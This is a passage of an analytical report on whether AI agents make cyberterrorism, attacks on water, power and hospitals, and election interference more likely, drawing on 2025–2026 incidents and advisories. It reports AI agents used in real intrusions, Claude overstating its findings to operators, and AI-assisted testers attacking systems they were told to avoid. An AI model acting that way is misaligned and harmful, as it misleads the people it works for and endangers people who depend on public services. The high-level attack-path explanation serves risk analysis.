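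Conway also thought that hiring hackers would be dangerous, because an outsider might be an informer and the terrorists couldn't tell whether he was any good. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer avoids the risk of hiring an informer, though a company that hosts a model might report the group to the police. The group would still have trouble judging the quality of the model's work. Claude overstated its findings to the Chinese operators who used it in 2025, and people who know nothing about hacking would be worse at noticing.

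The argument that terrorists have cheaper options than cyberattacks has weakened too, though how much depends on their aim. An AI-run attack on a small simulated company network now costs tens or hundreds of dollars, which is competitive with a car bomb but still more than a kitchen knife. Lone attackers with blades carried out nine of the 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025. Causing physical destruction through a computer also involves engineering problems that a cheap break-in doesn't solve.

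Bombs are less reliable than Conway's argument suggests. Of the 45 attacks Europol counted, authorities foiled 20 and another three failed. In September 2025, Belgian police caught two men because of their internet searches on how to make explosives. Someone planning a cyberattack doesn't have to buy chemicals or travel to the target, and could use a private copy of a model instead of a search engine. AI could therefore help attackers avoid being caught, regardless of how well it hacks. But a bomb that goes off will almost certainly hurt somebody, while a successful intrusion may have no effect the public notices.

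AI does very little to change the fact that a blackout or a hospital with disabled computers is less dramatic on television than an explosion. The worry that an attack would be mistaken for an accident was never as strong, because attackers can prove responsibility by announcing the attack in advance or publishing stolen files.

How much the pictures matter also varies between groups. Conway had mass-casualty jihadist attacks in mind. But left-wing and anarchist terrorists completed 11 attacks in the EU in 2025, mainly against buildings and vehicles, and Europol reports no victims. Their targets included industrial and financial companies. People who burn a company's vehicles to make a point might find wiping its computers a good substitute. If AI leads to more cyberterrorism, attacks like these on companies' computers may well come first.

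A terrorist group might also outsource small cyberattacks to sympathisers, as Conway suggested in a 2018 chapter, much as IS inspired strangers to drive vehicles into crowds without ever training them. In 2018 those sympathisers would have needed to know how to hack. AI agents make that much less of an obstacle, although each sympathiser would still have to choose a cyberattack over a vehicle attack.

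### Do the reasons for restraint still hold?

Scholars of conflict have other reasons to expect cyberattacks to achieve less than attackers hope. The strategist Carl von Clausewitz held that war is violent, is a means to an end and serves a political purpose. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. He saw cyberattacks as newer forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion that often let states do these things with less violence than before.

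Part of Rid's argument is about the meaning of the word "war", which AI can't affect. That part also offers limited comfort, since sabotaging a hospital is serious whatever we call it. His more useful observation is that code hurts people only indirectly, by making some other system fail dangerously. To do that, an attacker has to understand the particular system, and AI may make that knowledge easier to get. Rid's point that cyberattacks can replace violence applies much more to a government that wants to avoid a war than to a group that wants to kill people.

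Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) explains why even capable states get less from cyberattacks than they hope for. Attackers want speed, intensity (large effects) and control over what happens, but gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. A hurried attacker has less time to learn how the target works, so the effects will probably be smaller or harder to predict. A bigger attack is more likely to draw attention or spread too far. NotPetya, the destructive malware that Russia released in Ukraine in 2017, quickly caused billions of dollars of damage, but it spread around the world and also hit Russian companies.

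AI clearly speeds up attacks, as the fastest ARTEX attacks showed, but there is no sign of a similar gain in control. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with AI attacked systems they had been told to leave alone, compared with 2 of the 20 without it, although four participants accounted for 87% of the AI group's forbidden actions. Attackers using today's agents may be getting more speed but less control, much as Maschmeyer would expect.

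A reckless attacker can tolerate losing some kinds of control but not others. A terrorist group may not mind if its malware spreads to the wrong country, which makes the trade-off easier. But it still has to stay unnoticed until the damage is done and make the target fail in the way it intended. An AI agent that sets off alarms or breaks the wrong machine can ruin a terrorist's plan as easily as a spy's. Maschmeyer's limits therefore hold fairly well for a complicated attack on one chosen target, but much less well for indiscriminate damage.

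Deterrence by retaliation is less dependable. It works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and the attacker has something to lose and believes the victim will respond. North Korea has a government and territory to lose, but its nuclear weapons make a military response very risky. Iran was already under attack in March 2026, so a threat to bomb it would have added little. A new threat could still matter if the fighting stopped, or if Iran's leaders thought the attacks could get worse.

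A terrorist group is hard to deter because it has little territory to threaten and some of its members expect to die. The strikes on Hussain and his successor killed two hackers but do not appear to have deterred IS from hacking. If IS relied on AI agents, it would be less vulnerable to such strikes because it could replace a dead operator more easily.

AI also makes attackers harder to identify when many groups use the same tools. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI agents may exploit systems that others have already broken into, which would leave investigators with two sets of traces. This protects states that want to deny an attack. Terrorists usually want credit for their attacks, so they rarely rely on anonymity to avoid retaliation.

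### "Minimal technical expertise"

In its November alert, the FBI wrote that ARTEX lets "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on many targets at once, and that small groups can now run campaigns on a scale they couldn't before. If that is right, one of the main obstacles to terrorists mounting such attacks is gone, and they can do so without help from a state.

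RAND's tests of agents support the FBI's view for neglected, undefended systems. The attacks that the FBI singles out are weaker evidence. A group aligned with the Chinese state attacked ConnectWise's customers, and the attacker behind the South Korean thefts was careless but not necessarily a beginner. Greig reports that the ARTEX users Microsoft has seen are state-sponsored or after money. The published cases therefore show established attackers doing more, while the evidence of newcomers getting started comes mostly from experiments.

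Sceptics can answer that no terrorist group is known to have caused mass casualties with a cyberattack, which still appears to be true in December 2026. Conway knew of no case by 2018, Europol's figures for 2025 contain none, and the American alerts of autumn 2026 are about intrusions and theft. A group that killed many people this way would almost certainly claim it.

Terrorists did not manage a major cyberattack in the decades before AI agents, even though a rich organisation could have tried to buy one. In 2017 the EU's counterterrorism coordinator pointed out that Islamic State (IS) had the money to pay Russian hackers. IS may have held back because hiring strangers was risky, or because it preferred other weapons. If it preferred other weapons, easier access to hacking skills through AI won't change much.

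The four months or so since attackers took up ARTEX provide almost no evidence yet about whether AI has made a mass-casualty cyberattack by terrorists more likely. Even if AI had raised the chance to 10% a year, four months would still pass without such an attack about 97% of the time.

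## Could AI-enabled attacks stop power, water or hospitals?

Attackers using fairly simple methods have already shut off water pumps and cut off London hospitals' access to blood tests, without any known help from AI. Causing a long blackout or wrecking a power plant is much harder, because the attacker needs to understand the particular plant as well as get into its network. AI has made getting in easier, but there is less evidence that it can replace the engineering knowledge.

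### The computers that run machinery

Operational technology ranges from the screens in a control room to the small computers beside the machines. These computers are typically programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which run equipment such as pumps and valves.

Suppose a town stores its drinking water in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pumping station checks the water level many times a second, turning the pump on when the tank falls to 60% full and off when it reaches 90%. An engineer set those limits, but operators can monitor the level and change the limits from a control room that may be miles away.

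Many PLCs execute any properly formed command without checking who sent it, because their designers expected them to run on isolated networks. Utilities later connected many of them to the internet so that staff and contractors could check on a remote pump without driving to it. PLCs also stay in service for decades, sometimes long after the maker has stopped issuing patches.

### From getting in to causing damage

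An intruder who breaks into a water utility's office network still has to take several steps to reach the pumps. A well-run utility separates its office computers from its operational technology, so the intruder has to find a machine that connects to both. The intruder then has to work out what the numbers in the controller mean, because the controller may not label values such as the water level or the temperature of a motor. The utility's engineering drawings would explain these numbers, so an intruder has a reason to steal them.

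Suppose the intruder finds the right command and switches the pump off when the tank is 80% full. The tank still holds 1,600 cubic metres, and the town uses 100 an hour, so the water will last 16 hours. Well before then, the control room should get a low-level alarm and send someone to start the pump by hand. To cut off the town's water, the intruder would also have to fake the level reading or keep staff from running the pump.

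Causing lasting damage is harder still. An intruder who leaves the pump running to burst the tank will probably only send water down the overflow pipe. Dangerous processes usually have safety systems too, such as relief valves or separate controllers that shut the process down when the pressure gets too high. Attackers can try to disable these, but they can easily make mistakes. In 2017, intruders tampered with the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant and accidentally shut it down, which led to their discovery.

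### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

Three earlier attacks give an idea of how much work it took to cause a chosen physical effect before AI could help:

| | Stuxnet, Iran | Ukraine, December 2015 | Ukraine, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Around four years | At least six months inside the networks | About six months inside the network, plus purpose-built malware |
| Target | Uranium centrifuges at Natanz | Three regional electricity companies | One transmission substation near Kyiv |
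| Effect | Roughly 1,000 centrifuges out of use | About 225,000 customers without power | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand cut off |
| Duration | Damage spread over months | One to six hours | Just over an hour |

Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The malware reprogrammed Siemens controllers to change the speed of Iran's centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. As *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) notes, it could damage equipment and go undetected for long periods. Its makers knew how the centrifuges were arranged and had probably tested the code on real ones. The plant was not connected to the internet, so somebody most likely carried the malware in on a USB stick. The attack took all this work, yet Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium.

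The Russian hackers behind the 2015 blackout began with phishing emails in the spring. They stole passwords, reached the control networks and learned how the operators used their own software. On 23 December they used that software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations while the operators watched. They also wiped computers and disabled some of the equipment that relayed commands to the substations. Engineers drove out and closed the breakers by hand, so months of preparation caused an outage of only a few hours. A company with more automation and fewer field staff might have taken longer to restore power.

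In 2016 the same group used malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. It also seems to have been designed to disable protective devices, so that engineers might damage equipment when they restored the power. That part failed, apparently because of a programming error. The attackers had spent months preparing and had no easy way to rehearse against the real substation.

Attackers were already preparing faster before AI agents could help. When the group cut power in part of Ukraine again in October 2022, it may have needed as little as two months to develop the industrial part of the attack. AI could make the stage before that much shorter, since agents can now steal passwords and explore a weakly defended network in hours. It is less clear how much time they would save on choosing what to do to the machinery and making sure the attack works.

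### Why hospitals are easier to disrupt

Attackers can stop much of a hospital's work without touching its operational technology. Staff use ordinary computer systems to book appointments, order tests and read the results. Locking those systems with ransomware causes most of the damage, so attackers don't need to know how any medical device works.

On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Synnovis lost most of the software it used to receive requests and send out results, so its laboratories could do only a small part of their usual work. Hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly, so they used more type O, which most patients can safely receive. The National Health Service (NHS) appealed for donors because stocks of type O were running low.

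The two hospital trusts most affected postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, and Synnovis took months to restore all its services. The NHS linked the attack to about 170 cases of harm to patients, most of them minor. One patient died unexpectedly. In 2025, King's College Hospital's trust said a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to the death.

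There is no sign that Qilin needed AI for this. But an agent that can take over an ordinary company network can do most of what such an attack requires, and hospitals often have old equipment and few security staff. Hospitals can keep emergency care going with paper records and send some patients elsewhere, so an attack like this rarely stops all treatment, but it does make treatment slower and more dangerous.

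An attack on office systems can disrupt other essential services too. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days after ransomware hit its business computers. The criminals had not reached the pipeline's controls, but the company closed it as a precaution.

### The water attacks of July 2026

Attackers can also avoid much of the difficult work if the controllers themselves are on the internet. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes attacks on water utilities in at least seven states from 27 July. The attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of exposed controllers, so operators could no longer monitor or control some of their equipment. The effects included flooding and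 lost water pressure.

Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), the attacks led to boil-water notices and forced utilities to run equipment by hand for extended periods.

The campaign reached many water systems, but most of the attacks were minor. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July. Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) reports that many of the controllers were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall in between. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted attacks by state and rated their severity. Its figures, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's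 *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks, 36 of them in Minnesota. It rated all of them below medium severity except one in Georgia, where attackers locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, which it rated medium.

US officials blame Iran. Small Wars Journal says the damage may have been limited because Iran was holding back while sending a warning, or because it can't do much better. Either way, the attacks are poor evidence about AI. The FBI and EPA did not mention AI in their notice, and changing the password on an unprotected controller takes very little skill. The attackers also didn't need a particular effect at a particular plant, so they could skip the months of study that went into the Ukrainian blackouts.

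### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August, five US agencies reported that unidentified attackers were looking for Siemens S7 controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write scripts that exploited known weaknesses (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change the controllers' memory. Stuxnet had earlier been used to attack two of the same product lines.

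The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. Some of the targeted devices are safety controllers, and the defence industry also uses S7 equipment. Owners may not know they are at risk if an outside contractor set up the remote connection.

The agencies reported no physical damage. They listed equipment damage, safety incidents and halted production as possible consequences, and judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and developing their tools to prepare for later disruption. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

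The access attackers use to scout a plant can also let them disrupt it. The agencies saw the attackers write data to controllers as well as read it. An attacker could make a harmless change to test a script, then later use the same access to stop a pump. But an attacker who can change a value may not know which one to change, or how the plant's staff and safety systems will respond.

The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools, but they gave no figures and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Siemens played down the threat, pointing out that the advisory describes no new vulnerabilities and saying that it had not seen more attacks than usual (Starks, 2026, *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*). Siemens has a commercial reason to be reassuring, but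 it would also probably hear from customers whose equipment had failed.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, was more worried. In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026), he calls the campaign "the first half of an effects operation" and argues that the second half takes little effort. This is plausible if the attackers only want to switch something off, but the effort needed for a precise effect depends on how much they learned about the plant during the first half.

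### Volt Typhoon and access held in reserve

Governments worry about intruders who do no damage, because they may be waiting to attack during a war. In late 2022, Microsoft detected a break-in at a water system in Guam, a Pacific island with important American military bases. US intelligence agencies later concluded that China was behind it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

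The best-known group of this kind is Volt Typhoon, which US agencies say works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 they reported that it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had been inside some of them for at least five years. It remained in the network of a small public utility in Massachusetts for more than 300 days. The group relies mainly on stolen passwords and on administrative tools already on its victims' systems, so security software has little malware to find.

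A small town's water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want. American officials therefore concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, for example to slow the movement of troops in a war over Taiwan. China denies involvement. The break-ins don't prove an intention to attack, since a government might want the ability to attack without having decided to use it, or might want its rival to know it has that ability.

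Long-held access removes one of the main obstacles to a physical attack, the time needed to prepare it. An intruder can spend years collecting drawings and learning what the staff normally do, then act within minutes. But most of the access officials described was to office networks, so the group would still have had to reach the controllers. An intruder also loses access when a utility changes its passwords or replaces a machine.

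Volt Typhoon built up this access before today's AI agents existed. Agents could make this work cheaper by checking thousands of footholds, replacing any that fail and sorting through stolen documents. This might help China hold access to more targets in reserve, but it could matter more for smaller states that don't have the staff to maintain access to hundreds of utilities for years.

### Can AI supply the missing expertise?

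The clearest real case comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations, including a water utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, describes the utility breach in *AI in the Breach*, based on more than 350 recovered files.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial systems. Without being told what to look for, it identified the server as important and its login page as a possible way in. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got into the industrial systems.

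Within hours of the break-in, AI had given this attacker some of the knowledge needed to find operational technology. The attack did not get far enough to show whether the AI could have operated the plant. Dragos concluded that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, although they make these systems more visible to intruders. The company sells protection for such systems, so it had little to gain from understating the danger.

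Malware called ZionSiphon, apparently meant for Israeli water plants, shows what can happen when an attacker relies on AI for knowledge of the plant. A Dragos analyst quoted by CyberScoop found that the code was broken. The names it used to recognise a desalination plant and the settings meant to change chlorine levels were fictional, and a language model had probably guessed them. According to Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, making the malware work would easily take months of research into the particular victim, and probably a break-in to collect the information.

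Better models can do more when experts use them. The security company Forescout asked Claude to adapt an exploit that its researchers had built for one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on a different PLC model. Claude succeeded in eight hours for $536, but needed a lot of help from the researchers (Paganini, 2026, *$536 and 8 Hours*). Code that the AI wrote later in the project accidentally destroyed the device. Breaking equipment may be easier than controlling it, though a plant can usually replace a single ruined controller.

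According to Anthropic, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude recreate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. They estimate that this took three hours and would have taken several weeks without Claude. But they had built special tools for Claude and were working with a model that their own laboratory operates, advantages an attacker would not have at the start.

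Mythos Preview eventually completed AISI's simulated industrial attack, Cooling Tower, going from a foothold in the network to the end of the attack without human help. The result may reflect the simulation more than real plants, because nobody defends the simulated network and a failed attempt has no consequences for the model. At a real plant, one wrong command could trip a safety system and bring engineers to the site. AISI cautions that its results do not show how these abilities carry over to defended systems in the real world.

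### Which harms are within reach?

| Harm | What the attacker needs | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital or laboratory loses its computer systems for weeks | An ordinary break-in and ransomware | Many criminals, with or without AI |
| A local water system loses pressure or remote control | A poorly protected controller on the internet | Attackers with modest skills, with or without AI |
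| Part of a country loses power for a few hours | Access to control networks and knowledge of how operators use them | A skilled team, probably faster with AI |
| Chosen machinery breaks, or a dangerous process gets out of control | Detailed knowledge of the plant, testing and a way past the safety systems | Specialists, mostly working for states |
| A large region loses power for weeks | Damage to equipment at many sites that is slow to replace | Perhaps a few major states |

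AI seems more likely to help new attackers cause a short power cut soon than any other harm on this list. Much of the work behind the 2015 blackout was ordinary intrusion, and the attackers used the operators' own software to open the breakers. An agent that can explore an office network can probably learn to use such software from its manual. No case of this is publicly known yet. Nobody has shown that the outages of November 2026 were attacks, and the AI-assisted break-ins that agencies have described at infrastructure companies mostly involved access and theft.

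AI could also do serious harm by repeating simple attacks many times. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims in July had similar networks set up by outside contractors, so a method that works on one of a contractor's customers may work on the others.

This matters because manual control depends on having enough people. Suppose a regional utility has 40 pumping stations like the one described earlier, and five crews that each need two hours to reach a station and restart its pump. If an attacker stops two pumps, two crews can have them running again in two hours. If an AI agent stops all 40 at once, each crew has to visit eight stations, and the work takes 16 hours, by which time the last tanks are running dry. If the controllers no longer work and someone has to stay at each station, five crews cannot cover them all. The attacker can do this without defeating any safety systems or knowing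 much about pumps.

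## What is at risk for democracies in particular?

Democracies depend on elections as well as on power, water and hospitals. An attacker trying to interfere with democratic politics can target the election systems, the parties and candidates, the parliament and government, or the public's trust in the result. Paper ballots protect the vote count well, even against very capable AI. The other targets are easier to reach, and hackers reached several of them before AI agents existed.

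### Election systems

Voter registers are more exposed than voting machines because officials usually keep them on networked computers. An attacker who deleted or altered thousands of entries could cause long queues and lead poll workers to turn away eligible voters, perhaps mostly in areas that favour one candidate. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole information on about 500,000 voters from Illinois, according to US prosecutors, but a Senate investigation found no sign that it had changed any records. Backups limit the damage, and American voters whose names are missing can generally cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they have confirmed that the voter is eligible.

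By August 2021, hackers had breached the UK Electoral Commission through known flaws in its email server that it had not patched. The Commission didn't notice until October 2022. The hackers could read copies of the electoral registers with the names and addresses of about 40 million people. Britain later blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state. A hostile government could use such a list to trace dissidents who have moved abroad. The hackers could not have used the Commission's copies to stop anyone voting, because local councils keep the working registers. British voters also mark paper ballots, which people count by hand.

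In the United States, machines count most votes, but nearly all votes have a paper record that officials can check. Suppose a candidate loses by 49% to 51%. To reverse the result, an attacker who controls the machines has to switch slightly more than 1% of the votes. If officials pick 500 paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the margin is only 0.1 points, the attacker has to switch just over 0.05% of the votes, and officials need to check about 6,000 ballots for a 95% chance of finding a mismatch. Many states recount all the ballots in very close races.

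These checks depend on voters reviewing their paper ballots before casting them, officials keeping the ballots secure, and someone carrying out the audit. Some states audit much less thoroughly than others. But if the ballots are sound, the sophistication of the attack on the machines doesn't matter.

Local control also helps protect American elections. Nearly 10,000 local jurisdictions run them, with different equipment and procedures, and an attacker can't be sure in advance which jurisdictions will decide a close race. AI agents weaken this protection somewhat because they can attack hundreds of small offices at once, many of which have no full-time security staff. Local control therefore protects better against someone changing a national result than against someone disrupting voting in several places.

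### Parties and candidates

The theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016 shows how much a simple attack can achieve. In March, Russian military intelligence sent a fake Google security alert to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and used it to get into his email account. It also hacked the Democratic National Committee. WikiLeaks published almost 20,000 of the committee's emails three days before the party's convention, and the committee's chairwoman resigned. In the last month of the campaign, WikiLeaks published more than 50,000 of Podesta's emails.

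Donald Trump won the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so even a small effect could have mattered. But there is no good way to separate the leaks' effect from that of everything else that happened in those weeks.

A leak of this kind needs embarrassing material and someone willing to publish it. In 2024, Iranian hackers stole documents from Trump's campaign, and several large news organisations received them but chose not to publish. Such restraint is only a partial defence, since an independent journalist later put one of the documents online.

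The Chinese group Salt Typhoon took a different route in 2024, breaking into telephone companies. According to Greig, this allegedly gave it access to communications from the phones of Trump, his running mate, JD Vance, and several Democratic leaders. A campaign can't fix its phone company's network, but its staff can use encrypted messaging apps, which hide the content of messages from anyone listening on the network. Nobody is known to have leaked what Salt Typhoon collected. A spy service may gain more from knowing what the next president says in private than from leaking it to the press.

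None of these attacks needed AI. AI will probably make campaigns easier to attack, because they are temporary organisations that hire quickly, and their staff often use personal accounts. An AI agent could write a different message to every employee and try to break into each account. It could also search 50,000 stolen emails overnight for the few worth leaking, or write convincing forgeries to mix in with the real ones.

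### Parliaments and governments

Parliaments and ministries are natural targets for spies. In 2015, hackers took at least 16 gigabytes of data from the German parliament, including members' emails, and it had to shut down its network to rebuild parts of it. Germany blamed Russian military intelligence.

In the autumn of 2026, several democratic governments found intruders who had used AI, or seemed to have used it. The evidence for AI's involvement varies:

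| Target | Known damage | Was AI used? | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Personnel systems disrupted for more than 10 days | Confirmed by the Commission | Not named |
| US intelligence agencies | Some unclassified information exposed | Reported by anonymous sources | China-linked hackers suspected |
| Canadian government | About 125,000 documents compromised | Suspected by the government | Not named |
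| UK welfare and pensions department | Some services forced offline | Confirmed by the prime minister | Not named |

On 22 October, the European Commission noticed the first signs of a cyberattack on its internal systems. Four weeks later, its spokesperson confirmed "that this was done with AI tools," according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026). He did not name the tool, but Politico reported that it was ARTEX, the AI attack framework behind many of the autumn's intrusions, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The attack affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general, and the Commission knew of no ransom demand, so the attackers' aim is unclear.

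The American case is less certain. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Straits Times, reports that the intruders got into a system that searches public material for useful intelligence. The victims included the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. The article's sources said classified material was not at risk. A record of the analysts' searches could still be valuable to a rival.

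On 24 November, investigators did not yet know who was responsible. They suspected China partly because the hackers had apparently used ARTEX, but this was weak evidence, since North Korean groups and ordinary criminals use it too. By 4 December, officials were more confident. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that they thought hackers linked to China had "most likely" broken into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Officials may have found better evidence by then, but they did not publish any. CISA declined to comment, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), and China routinely denies such accusations.

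Many other American departments disclosed breaches in the same weeks that autumn. Greig lists the Departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice, as well as the federal courts, but the list does not show that AI was behind each breach.

The intrusion at Global Affairs Canada "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", according to the department's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026). The attackers got into the system that companies use to apply for export permits. *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026) reports that the breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations. Export permits cover weapons and other sensitive goods, so a foreign government could use the documents to learn which firms make which goods and who buys them.

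Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and said that AI tools had "enabled" the attack on the welfare and pensions department (ABC News, *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*, 2026). "Enabled" could mean that the attack would have failed without AI, or only that the attackers used it. Canada did not link its own case to the British or European ones.

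Defenders caused some of the disruption themselves. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, and Canada did the same while it installed patches. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, blamed the speed at which governments now have to react. Shutting the services down was probably the right decision each time, but it means attackers can interrupt public services without controlling them, if they move fast enough to make officials switch them off.

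There is no public sign that any of these intrusions changed a government decision or affected an election. Governments usually protect their most sensitive material by keeping it on separate networks, which seems to have worked in the American case. This offers much less protection for benefits, payroll and permit systems, which their users must be able to reach.

### The US midterms of November 2026

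The American midterm elections took place on 3 November, in the middle of this wave of attacks. Officials reported no significant intrusion into election systems that day.

The closest case was in one state, where the election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services. *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the office saw five spikes in traffic to the web page that shows voters where to find ballot drop boxes. On election day, such spikes might come from an attempt to overload the page or from many people looking for a drop box. By 9:30 that evening, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation. Voting had small glitches but few major problems, according to *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026).

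These reports are fairly good evidence that nobody disrupted the voting on a large scale, because voters and journalists would have noticed. They are much weaker evidence that nobody broke in quietly, because they all date from election day or the night after it. The UK Electoral Commission, for example, took more than a year to discover its intruders.

The federal government was also monitoring election threats less closely than before. During earlier elections, CISA ran a war room to share intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. In 2026 it was "largely absent", according to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had cut about 1,000 of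 the agency's employees and $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of which helped election officials. Some officials paid private companies for this help instead. In its plan, CISA warned of software flaws and hacks of voter databases, but said that many long-standing election practices can deal with such threats.

Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) similarly credits paper ballots and advance planning. Verified Voting campaigns for paper ballots, so this view is unsurprising. A quiet election day also can't show how well the safeguards would withstand a serious attack, since there may not have been one.

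### Trust in the result

An attacker can damage an election without changing any votes if enough people believe the votes were changed. In May 2014, hackers planted a false result in the computers of Ukraine's election commission, showing a far-right candidate as the winner. The paper ballots were never at risk, and officials removed the false result shortly before it would have appeared on the commission's website, but Russian state television broadcast it anyway. An AI agent that can take over an ordinary web server could attempt the same attack on any election office that posts its results online.

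False claims can also spread without any attack. In October 2026, a sister of the singer Dolly Parton said that a voting machine had switched her vote. Officials found no evidence that it had, according to *Dolly Parton's sister claimed a voting machine switched her vote* (Nissenbaum, 2026). Such complaints often come from badly calibrated touchscreens or voters' own mistakes. On election day, equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote, according to *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (PBS News, 2026) found no verified examples of wrongdoing in the hours before the polls closed.

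News about AI may make claims that voting machines were hacked easier to believe. Someone who has read that hackers used AI to get into the CIA's systems may find it plausible that they also got into a county's voting machines, even though those machines are usually offline and there are usually paper records of the votes that can be counted.

Politicians can also exploit this. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) reports that senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for President Trump to allege foreign interference if he disliked the results. They wanted to be able to reach intelligence officials immediately if he made that claim. This would have helped only if the officials were willing to contradict him and the public believed them.

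Paper ballots protect an election's result better than they protect public confidence in it. Audits are the best answer to a false claim, but they mostly persuade people who are open to persuasion. Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand in November 2020 and confirmed Joe Biden's victory there, yet many of Trump's supporters still believed that the voting machines had been rigged.

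### Are democracies more exposed than other countries?

Private companies own much of the critical infrastructure in most democracies, and governments often can't simply order them to patch it. Public services are also split between many small bodies. The United States alone has about 90,000 local governments, most of which couldn't afford a security team like the CIA's. Open government helps attackers a little, because they can find officials' names and jobs online. Free media will also publish damaging leaks that a censor would suppress.

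Elections are where the risks to democracies differ most clearly from those to authoritarian states. Everyone knows the dates in advance, and elections work only if the losers accept the result. An authoritarian ruler who decides the outcome beforehand has little to fear from hacked voting machines.

The list of known victims depends on who discloses breaches, although it seems to support this view, since most of the governments that reported AI-assisted attacks in the autumn of 2026 were democratic. If two countries each suffer 100 breaches, and one discloses 40 while the other discloses 4, the first will appear to have been breached ten times as often. Canada announced its breach five days after finding it and gave the number of documents a day later. The Commission confirmed its attack only after Politico had written about it, which shows that a free press can also bring breaches to light.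 In 2022, somebody offered for sale what they said were the records of a billion people, taken from the Shanghai police, and the Chinese government never publicly acknowledged the theft.

The list of victims also depends on who is attacking. Many of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have traced so far led to China, and Chinese state hackers don't usually attack their own government. Democracies can therefore appear among the victims even if their networks are no weaker than those of other countries.

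Authoritarian states also have serious weaknesses. They collect a great deal of data on their citizens and tend to keep it in a few places, so a single break-in can expose almost everyone. State-owned infrastructure can be just as outdated as privately owned infrastructure, and sanctions can make it harder to get security updates. In July 2025, hackers opposed to the governments of Russia and Belarus claimed responsibility for an attack on Aeroflot, Russia's state-controlled airline, which had to cancel dozens of flights. As open-weight models improve, dissidents and exiles can use AI agents too, and a government that relies on secrecy may have more to lose from a leak than one that already faces daily public criticism.

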